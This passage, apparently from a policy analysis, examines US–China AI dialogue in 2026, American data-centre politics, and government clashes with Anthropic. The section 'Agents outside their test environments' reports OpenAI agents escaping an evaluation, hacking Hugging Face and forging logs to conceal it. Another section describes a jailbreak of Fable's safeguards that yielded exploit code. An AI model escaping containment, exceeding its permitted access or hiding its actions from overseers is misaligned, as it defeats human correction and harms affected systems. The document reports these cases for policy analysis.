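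Controls on American models alone could not remove that danger, because Chinese companies were also building frontier models, and some released the weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download. By September, officials in Washington were worried about a future Chinese model as capable as Mythos, and Chinese firms had already unveiled what they described as similar products. Officials who feared hackers therefore had a reason to talk to Beijing even if they trusted every American developer.

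Trump was more hesitant. After the Beijing summit he told Fox News that AI was "mostly a great thing", according to a transcript in Geopolitechs. He said it was hard to agree on guardrails with a competitor, then said "we want to have some guardrails". He did not say what danger the guardrails should prevent.

The American aim had become less specific by September. Four days before the New York meeting, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bessent had said he was open to discussing "shared risks". One of Chen's sources said that the United States wanted to cooperate on monitoring "AI-directed cyberattacks" and had floated asking American and Chinese AI laboratories to "police themselves" and share information. That term could cover both attacks by a gang using an AI agent and attacks by an agent that nobody told to attack. The United States also wanted to complain that Chinese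 companies were training their models on the output of American ones, which is as much a commercial grievance as a safety concern.

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent raised loss of control by including human oversight among the topics, and he spoke of a growing need "to engage in new areas of risk management" as the technology advanced. But ten days later, when he described the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, he also returned to the risk of misuse. According to AsiaOne, he argued that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

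Bessent's stated aim therefore widened, though mostly in the topics he hoped to discuss. The incident channel is firmer evidence of this widening, because a line for reporting serious incidents involving one's own models is also useful when a model does something its developer did not intend. If the two governments worried only about criminals obtaining a powerful model, they would mainly need to agree on how to guard their models and whom to give them to.

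### Agents outside their test environments

Several such incidents became public between the two summits. In July, OpenAI models undergoing an internal evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts more than two million AI models. OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 21 July, according to *Who's watching the machines?* (Yang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state magazine Beijing Review. The company concluded that its models had become "hyperfocused" on the evaluation and had gone to "extreme lengths" to get the solution.

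In late August, OpenAI and cybersecurity researchers gave a more troubling account. Nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models had taken part, and they had tried to hide their actions by forging logs, the records engineers use to reconstruct what happened on a system. OpenAI's explanation implies that the models were still pursuing their assigned task, using methods nobody had approved. They could have hidden the evidence for the same reason, because an agent can't finish its task if its operators catch it. But the concealment also makes this a more serious example of loss of control, since people can't correct behaviour they don't know about.

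The Hugging Face attack, which Yang presents as the first real cyberattack by an AI agent without human direction, may not have been the first. On 4 September Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website that spring and turned it into a bulletin board for other agents. *US v China* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times, pointed out that the breach of the Australian Medicare service took place in June, but the news broke only on the second day of Xi's visit to Washington.

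Trump and Xi decided in May that their governments would talk, before any of these three incidents became public, so the incidents cannot explain that decision. On 10 May, days before the Beijing summit, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted to establish "a channel of communication" about AI, though its form was undecided.

The incidents may have influenced the form of the American proposal. In May, American officials had spoken of communication in general. By 20 September, two months after the Hugging Face case became public, Bessent was proposing a mechanism for notifying the other side of AI incidents. The timing suggests a link, but no public statement connects the two. In remarks the Associated Press reported, Bessent compared AI to "any cross-border activity" that benefits from transparency, and named no incident. The Medicare story broke four days after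 his proposal, so it could have influenced him only if he already knew of the breach.

Chen's report describes the Hugging Face and German cases alongside the American agenda, but none of the officials or sources it quotes says the cases prompted that agenda. The people who did make the connection were outside the American government. Xiao (2026), a scholar in Beijing, cited the growing number of incidents in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* when she called the two-year gap in official talks remarkable. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thought both governments wanted to be able to manage a crisis that crossed borders.

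American officials had a reason to avoid discussing the incidents in public. All three involved an American company's models, and raising them just before a summit would have supported the Chinese complaint, which Singer also described, that the United States regulates its most advanced models too lightly. The incidents may therefore have mattered to officials despite their silence, but without public statements, timing is the only evidence for a link.

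### Was the fear shallow?

In a CSIS analysis, Aalok Mehta and Lauryn Williams wrote that Mythos had done "very little to change the overall approach of the administration". Most of the large developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, so the June order mainly extended an existing practice to more agencies. The order's opening line also attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation. The argument is that if officials had really believed the next model could bring down a bank, they would have done more than ask companies to share it for a month.

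Other evidence supports this view. While preparing for the talks with China, the United States urged the other members of the Group of 20 not to write rules for AI. The German Marshall Fund's *A Tap on the Brakes?* (2026) reports that the agency that defends civilian networks had shrunk from 3,400 staff to 2,200 under Trump, and that CAISI had only 20 to 30 full-time employees. Many of the departures may have come before Mythos, and the June order expanded a hiring programme for cybersecurity specialists, reportedly by 800 people. But the German Marshall Fund did not expect the new hires to make up for the losses.

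The objection is strongest against the claim that officials had come to fear losing control of AI, because anyone with that fear would want the power to stop a release, and the order withholds it. The objection is weaker against the claim that they feared hackers. The obvious response to a model that finds unknown software flaws is to find and repair them first, which requires early access to the model and quick distribution of repairs. The order provides for both, with short deadlines, and puts the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse. A licensing system would not have repaired banks' software or covered Chinese models.

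Even so, the government's wish for early access does not prove fear, because an agency would have asked for the same 30 days whether it wanted to use Mythos against foreign networks or defend American ones. Görgen warns that a model which goes first to the NSA for classified testing becomes part of one country's intelligence apparatus before it has passed any public safety review. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said that it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access.

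The order is also a poor measure of what each official believed, because officials fought over it. Bessent's private warnings and his work with the banks show more concern than the final text does. Fear of Mythos seems to have influenced Trump much less than it influenced several of his senior officials. He cancelled an order that imposed nothing on AI companies because he thought it might slow them down, and he approved the next version only after Sacks had helped to shorten the review.

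The German Marshall Fund calls the order a "small but meaningful shift" because the White House had accepted that the government had a role in making AI secure. It attributes the change to both Mythos and the coming midterm elections. The elections may well have influenced the decision to issue a public order, but they are less likely to explain the first steps in April, when Bessent was urging reviews inside the government and voters could not have given him credit for it.

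The administration could issue a weak order at home and still have a real interest in talking to China. Sacks argued that the danger would soon come from models outside American control. Someone who accepted that argument could oppose every new rule for American companies and still want Beijing to keep powerful Chinese models away from criminals. This would explain why an administration that rejected regulation was willing to discuss AI with its main rival, and why its early agenda was mostly about cyberattacks. Some Republicans in Congress were open to talks. Senator James Lankford of Oklahoma told Semafor in May that the two countries needed a dialogue about "parameters" to reach some kind of international agreement.

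Mehta told the Los Angeles Times that same month that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because most of them saw the technology as a race that only one country could win. The officials who did want the talks had so far persuaded Trump to sacrifice very little for safety. Under the June order, an American developer loses at most 30 days, and only if it volunteers.

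## How far did opposition to data centres push American leaders towards AI rules?

While Bessent worried about hackers and banks, many Americans were angry about data centres, the large buildings of computers that train and run AI models. Elections give leaders a reason to respond to such anger, and the German Marshall Fund attributed the June order on AI security partly to the approaching midterms. Voters might have pushed Trump towards talks with China in the same way.

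"AI rules" can refer to rules for data centres or rules for AI models. Data centre rules cover where a company may build, who pays for the extra power lines and what tax breaks the owner gets. Model rules might, for example, require tests before release. The dialogue with China is about models and their uses, and a voter can care a great deal about data centres without having any view on models.

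### What people object to

The polling company Gallup first asked about data centres in a survey of 2–18 March 2026. The sample was 1,000 adults, according to Engadget's *Americans really don't want AI data centers close to their homes*. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that 71 percent of respondents opposed "the construction of a data center in your area" to support AI, 48 percent strongly. Only 7 percent strongly favoured it. People often object to large projects near their homes, but in the same survey only 53 percent opposed a local nuclear power plant.

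In April Gallup asked a separate panel to explain their views in their own words. Half of the opponents mentioned the resources data centres use, including 18 percent who named water, which cools the computers, and 18 percent who named energy. Another 16 percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five worried about traffic, population growth or the loss of land for other uses, and a similar share worried about economic harm, such as higher utility bills or the use of taxpayers' money. Among supporters, 55 percent mentioned jobs.

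By the autumn, electricity bills were the most common complaint in at least one poll. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) cites a TrueDot.ai survey of 1,952 registered voters, dated 29 October and paid for by OpenAI. Asked what worried them about data centres, 23 percent chose higher electricity bills, ahead of harms from AI (15 percent), strain on the grid (15 percent) and water use (13 percent). The two surveys are too different to show that people's priorities had changed. In both, though, most of the opposition concerned the effects of the data centre itself, and only a minority mentioned the technology inside it.

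Majorities in both parties opposed local data centre construction, but Democrats did so more often and more strongly. The table combines results from Gallup, the CBS News exit poll as Lundry reports it, and an August survey by University of Massachusetts researchers, who described it in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

| Survey | People asked | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
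|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, March 2026 (strongly opposed only) | 1,000 adults | 48% | 56% | 48% | 39% |
| University of Massachusetts, August 2026 | 1,000 adults | 65% | 76% | 67% | 52% |
| CBS News exit poll, November 2026 | Midterm voters | 76% | 87% | 78% | 62% |

NBC's exit poll also found 76 percent opposed. The two networks have long shared an exit poll, so the matching figures may come from the same interviews. Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction*, published on 23 November, shows a smaller majority.

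All of these questions were about a nearby data centre, and opposition is lower when data centres are farther away. When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about data centres across the country, 40 percent supported them and 40 percent opposed them. Opposition rose to 52 percent for data centres in New Jersey and 65 percent for their own town. Gallup's seven-in-ten figure is therefore a poor measure of how many Americans want the country to build fewer data centres, and an even worse one of how many want limits on AI.

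### From zoning disputes to campaign advertisements

Less than a year before the midterm campaign, state leaders of both parties were competing for data centres with tax incentives and promises of infrastructure, according to *The GOP'S Data Center Panic* (Elliott, 2026). Public support for a local data centre then fell within six months, from a little under half in earlier polls to about 20 percent in the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project*, which surveyed more than 3,200 adults.

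In February, the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centres. Residents gathered enough signatures to put the four rezonings on the November ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80 percent of voters still voted to overturn the rezonings. Some of the anger was about being ignored. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent of voters said that politicians who "aren't listening" had affected their vote, compared with 23 percent who cited the data centres themselves.

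By August, politicians were responding to the backlash. Elliott describes Republicans in Texas, Michigan and Florida scrambling to join it, and ABC News' *Governors' races are being increasingly buffeted by the toxic politics* (2026) reports that more governors were changing their positions or taking steps to restrain data centres. Pressure also came from the right. In Wisconsin, the Democratic candidate for governor, David Crowley, opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent pushed him to take a harder line.

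Trump, by contrast, wrote that same month that communities should refuse data centres only "if they want to end up being backwards and poor", as quoted in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Congressional Republicans did propose the Ratepayer Protection Act to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need, but it failed to pass.

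Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026).

### The November vote

On 3 November Democrats won control of Congress and ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. All five new governors had taken a hard line on data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat the sitting governor, Greg Abbott, after promising to halt approvals of new data centres. In Ohio, Amy Acton won the governorship and Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat for the Democrats, beating Jon Husted, the sponsor of the Ratepayer Protection Act, by about five points. In his advertisements, Brown called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and accused him of giving away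 $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires.

In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews defeated Senator Darline Graham, whom she had nicknamed "Data Center Darline", in one of the night's biggest surprises. Andrews' advertisements presented Graham as more interested in promoting Trump's data centre than in lowering the cost of living, so they were also about prices and loyalty to the president.

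Voters decided on data centres directly in dozens of local measures. Lundry counted 47 in ten states and found that the side favouring restrictions won 46, usually by a wide margin. Ballotpedia, an election reference site, used a narrower count and found 40 of 41. These places were not representative of the country, because a town is more likely to hold such a vote if its residents are already upset. The 47 measures also drew only about 260,000 votes in total. Support for restrictions was lower when the question was more abstract, averaging 64 percent in measures that did not name data centres, compared with 76 percent in those that did.

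State and local governments are likely to write more rules about data centres. Data Center Watch, a project of an AI security consultancy, found that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation or restrictions on data centres, and 12 supported a ban or moratorium. Two days after the elections, OpenAI asked policymakers for "clear rules" on how the industry builds, along with new commitments to the communities where it operates.

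### How the industry's money fared

AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. They spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Anthropic supports the other network, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic's chief executive gave Public First $1 million, and the company gave millions to an associated nonprofit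 on condition that none of the money went to elections.

The two networks' largest fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear victory for either network.

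After that the networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The campaign finance observers Sledge interviewed thought the committees had realized how unpopular AI was. The largest exception was South Carolina, where two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham.

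White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by AI or cryptocurrency committees had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. But most of the committees' money came from cryptocurrency firms, which spent $64 million against Brown in Ohio alone. The result is therefore weak evidence of how voters treated candidates who supported the AI industry. A more informative tally by Fortune, cited by Stan, shows that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If they had lost because they supported the industry, those backed by Public First should have done better.

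### Did data centres decide the elections?

Newsweek presented the results as a defeat for AI's supporters. It had rated every member of Congress on a scale from 1 for "AI Skeptic" to 5 for "AI Booster", and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were boosters. Newsweek did not give the share of boosters among the Republicans who won, so we can't tell from this figure whether boosters were more likely to lose than other Republicans.

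Suppose 80 percent of House Republicans were boosters. If 15 Republicans chosen at random had lost their seats, at least 13 of them would have been boosters about 40 percent of the time. If only 60 percent were boosters, this would happen about 3 percent of the time, and AI would look like a possible reason for the defeats. Even then, it might not be the cause, because four of the 13 came from Pennsylvania, where a statewide swing against Republicans could have defeated all four regardless of their views on data centres. A fair test would compare boosters and sceptics in districts that were equally close before the campaign.

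How much voters say data centres mattered to them depends on the question. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In the Associated Press's voter poll, about a quarter called AI data centres "crucial". In TrueDot's survey, 3 percent named data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote, which put them 14th of 15 issues.

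TrueDot also ran an experiment that explains part of the gap. It asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33 percent said that data centres had influenced them. Many people will say an issue had some influence unless they are first given the chance to say it had none. OpenAI had an interest in the lower number, but random assignment makes the 24-point difference hard to dismiss.

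Voters in NBC's poll also rated other matters much higher, led by government corruption (90 percent) and the cost of living (89 percent), then the war in Iran and immigration enforcement. Lundry concludes that the election was about affordability, and that data centres were the part of that issue people could see and vote against. Christian Britschgi of the libertarian magazine Reason accepts the link with prices but concludes instead that anger about data centres fed the wider anger. He also points out that 3 percent is a lot for an issue that nobody would have put first in 2024.

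Britschgi mentions a finding that counts against his side: Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who did not. He suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so Democrats had less to gain by attacking them. Campaigns may also have used the message most in the hardest races. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports a poll that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, but Climate Power, an advocacy group with a stake in the result, released the poll.

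CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most self-identified Republicans opposed a data centre in their area and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Opposition to data centres probably helped Democrats slightly, and perhaps decided some close races. The evidence does not show a larger effect, and Trump's unpopularity for other reasons could account for much of the result.

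### Republican voters and rules for models

Polling suggests that Republican voters were open to rules for AI models as well as data centres. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, cites a poll of Republican voters published on 22 May by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In the poll, 79 percent wanted the government to test models for safety before release, and 87 percent wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. These results warrant caution because the institute has an interest in the issue, and because few people would oppose blocking a model that the question describes as a national security threat.

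Still, Trump's supporters were split over AI. In the same week, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including the former adviser Steve Bannon, signed an open letter urging him to test and approve powerful models before release. Many worried about jobs and children, and some religious conservatives regarded AI as a kind of idol. These concerns had little to do with zoning. Sacks, Musk and the technology investors who had helped bring Trump to office took the other side. Trump sided with the investors that week when he cancelled the signing of his AI order.

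In Congress, by contrast, Newsweek found the parties' average positions close on AI safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and far apart only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Of these issues, data centres have the least connection to the talks with Beijing.

### From a local building to a dialogue with Beijing

Anger about data centres could have contributed to the talks only indirectly, because a warning line to Beijing would not lower anyone's electricity bill. It might have done so in at least three ways.

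Opposition to data centres might have grown into a general demand to restrain AI, which the government then tried to meet abroad as well as at home. Some politicians have made that demand. *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram 2026) counts 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who have made statements taking catastrophic risks from AI seriously. These are one author's ratings, first drafted by an AI model, and the House ratings were checked less. They also record concern about AI without tracing it to data centres. The demand had little effect on Trump in May. He would not sign even a voluntary testing scheme to please Bannon's letter-writers, so he is unlikely to have opened talks with China for their sake a week earlier.

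Trump played down the talks, which he probably would not have done if he had wanted them to make him look responsible to nervous voters. In the week of the September summit he publicly rejected global control of AI, and the White House released its account of the dialogue late on a Friday night. The clearest sign of concern for AI's image that month was an executive order, mentioned in *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of Newsweek's reporting, that told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump's dislike of the older phrase explains that order at least as well as the polls do.

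The most plausible link between opposition to data centres and AI talks with China is the argument that the Chinese will overtake Americans if Americans slow down. Opponents of AI rules often make this argument, and Trump used it when he put off his order in May. A politician who wants to restrict AI can answer that China should accept limits too, and talks with Beijing make that answer more believable. Senator Bernie Sanders came close to this approach in the spring, when he invited two Chinese scholars to a panel on the "existential threat" from AI. Allies of the technology industry attacked him for it, according to *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026).

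But Sanders was not negotiating with China. The officials who were negotiating had little need for the answer, because they were not proposing to slow American companies down. Many politicians who oppose data centres also want to beat China. On Newsweek's national security scale, where a higher score means more support for competing with China, Democrats averaged 3.9 and Republicans 4.4.

The timing also makes it unlikely that voters played a large role. A senior American official was already talking about a channel with Beijing on 10 May, and Trump and Xi agreed to the dialogue that week, almost six months before the vote. Gallup published its poll on 13 May, the day Trump's visit to China began. Data centres became a leading campaign issue only over the summer, though the backlash was already in the news in May and the White House could have acted on what it expected voters to want. Trump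 defended data centres more outspokenly as the anger grew, and the published terms of the dialogue did not mention them.

The defeat also produced no clear change of course. Bessent's broad speech of 10 November, which discussed testing and human judgment, came a week after the vote and could be a response to it. However, he had proposed an incident channel seven weeks before the speech. Trump did not withdraw his rejection of global rules, and on 20 November Bessent was still arguing that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The vote may matter more in 2027, when the new Democratic majorities can hold hearings and write bills, though the Associated Press notes that Trump could stall any federal crackdown on data centres.

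### The claim that China paid for the protests

Some supporters of the industry suggested that Beijing was behind the opposition to data centres. Capelouto described this in early May as an emerging theory. One version relied on Chinese state media reports about the energy costs of American data centres. The head of the American Edge Project, a technology industry lobbying group, wrote that Beijing "is trying to talk us into handcuffing ourselves".

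Experts told Capelouto that it was far-fetched to think China was driving the backlash in any meaningful way. Samm Sacks, the New America scholar, said that Chinese state media tend to exploit arguments Americans are already having and were probably "riding that wave". Publishing articles about the backlash is also very different from funding it.

Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and regular guest on Fox News, made a specific accusation that Chinese money was funding groups opposed to data centres in Utah. China Daily's *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026) reports that the groups denied it, O'Leary later admitted he had no evidence, and Fox News apologized on air. China Daily is a state newspaper with an interest in the story, but it is unlikely to have invented an on-air apology by an American network.

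A small covert campaign could exist undetected, but it would be unlikely to explain why most Republicans, most Democrats and four-fifths of the voters in Wilmington, Ohio, took the same side. The accusation matters to the dialogue mainly because opponents can use it against American politicians who favour both restrictions at home and talks with Beijing, by saying that both policies help China.

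## Do the two governments want rules in order to restrain their own AI companies?

Voters mostly objected to the buildings that AI companies put up near them, while governments are concerned because a few firms can now make decisions whose effects states once expected to control. In April 2026, Anthropic shared Mythos only with selected partners, and so chose which companies could look for their own security flaws first. A company could also disrupt an occupation by selling a cheap AI agent that does the same work, or interfere with its government's foreign policy by selling a model to the wrong buyer.

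A government that resents the power of its AI companies might want international rules even if it had little fear of AI itself, because the rules would give officials grounds to demand tests, reports or delays. Both governments have clashed with leading technology companies, but often over issues other than safety.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms let the military use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*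 (2026), the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance when they wrote existing law. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk", a designation that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military computer systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The court later pointed out that these threats conflict, since the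 first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The following Monday Bessent, who would later lead the talks with China, announced that the Treasury was also ending its use of Anthropic's products.

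Two courts have since reached different conclusions. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and it based its case mainly on a loss of trust. The court also noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official had emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

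On 25 September, the day the White House published its account of the dialogue with China, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. The majority found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing national security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to Clearinghouse's litigation summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In late November, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

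The Pentagon's case is stronger than Hegseth's posts suggested. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier of critical technology creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. One Pentagon official testified that Anthropic's leaders had said the department would need to call them in real time to request an exception to a limit. A commander could reasonably object to that. However, the Pentagon could have solved the problem by choosing another supplier, as the California court said it was free to do. It did not need to forbid its contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

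### The order on Fable 5

In June the government made nearly the opposite objection, that Anthropic's restrictions were too weak. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later the government ordered it to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including US residents and its own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

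Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7, built by the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from using an American model for something that a Chinese model could already do. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but it named the models it had tested, so others could check its claim.

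The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests, and CyberScoop expected it to make Fable less useful for defending networks. Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to its most advanced models, quick notice of serious ways around its safeguards, and computing power for government tests. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

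Trump's executive order of 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing, yet ten days later the Commerce Department in effect took a model off the market. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department probably relied on a 2018 export control law, which lets officials notify a company by private letter that it needs a licence for certain exports. Officials had often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip equipment, but had never restricted access so broadly. American officials therefore have more power over AI companies than the June order suggests, although they used it without publishing the directive or explaining their reasons.

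Their motive is disputed. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (Brennan Center, 2026) reports suspicions that the feud with the Pentagon played a part, though allies of the administration denied that it did. Officials learned of a flaw, acted quickly and relented after the company had fixed it, which is consistent with real concern about misuse. But the same department did not impose similar controls on other companies' models, and Anthropic says some of them could do what Fable had done.

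In February the government punished Anthropic for limits that officials considered too strict, and in June it made the company tighten its safeguards. Officials applied different safety standards in the two cases, but both times they insisted that the government have the final decision.

The incidents involving OpenAI's agents exposed the separate problem of late disclosure. The public learned of the Medicare breach and the hijacked German website only months after they happened. The incident channel depends on prompt reports from developers, but the reported American idea of asking AI laboratories to "police themselves" would let the companies decide when to report.

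### China's crackdown and its reversal

The Chinese government has gone much further in disciplining technology companies, and it began before ChatGPT existed. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market debut of Ant Group, the financial technology affiliate of the online retailer Alibaba, at the last minute. They later fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed its shares in the United States.

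The official complaints differed, but *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) treats the cases as parts of one Communist Party campaign to reassert its power over the country's leading technology companies. State entities also took seats on some companies' boards, and the government devastated the private tutoring industry, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars.

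Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel weak. During the crackdown, Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and the economy grew by 8.4 percent in 2021, so leaders thought the country could withstand the damage. In late 2022, ChatGPT showed that China had fallen behind, and new American export controls threatened its supply of advanced chips. Economic growth fell to 3.1 percent that year.

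The change soon affected the rules for AI companies. In April 2023 the internet regulator proposed strict requirements for generative AI, including a standard of accuracy for training data and outputs that Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible to meet. Chinese scholars publicly criticized the draft and suggested changes, while Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly. The final version in July adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. Companies and their allies had persuaded a regulator to relax its rules, even in a one-party state, when the country seemed to be falling behind in AI.

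Beijing has continued to intervene since then, though often for other reasons. A revised competition law, in force since October 2025, bars online platforms from forcing merchants to sell below cost, but it is part of a campaign against price wars and has little to do with AI. Other measures aimed to keep the United States from gaining skilled people and technology. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. In January 2026 the commerce ministry said it would review the purchase by Meta, the owner of Facebook, of Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. These latter measures do restrain China's AI industry, but Beijing is using them to compete with Washington.

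### What the companies asked for

Some of the companies were asking for rules. Amodei argued in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Trump's executive order should go further. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that automates AI research. Two days after the article, the government suspended access to his company's newest models. Anthropic responded that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

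Amodei went further on 12 September, less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, and called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which convinced Amodei that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over computers across the entire internet.

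He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of advanced ones. He now believes that current models can teach them a great deal, and that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier company gives independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Amodei wants governments to require it of other companies.
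- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that those governments comply.

Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) reports that the heads of some of the largest AI companies soon added their support. China's foreign ministry instead condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Amodei had said that a global slowdown required cooperation with China, but also that the United States should slow China's progress, partly by keeping its chip restrictions. Chinese officials had reason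 to be suspicious, because Amodei was asking them to cooperate on safety while remaining behind the United States.

On 23 September Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, addressed the UN Security Council. Amodei proposed small universal agreements and a global alert system, and Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents. Altman also said that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Roytburg observed that Altman's statement undercut the industry's usual claim to be trapped in a race.

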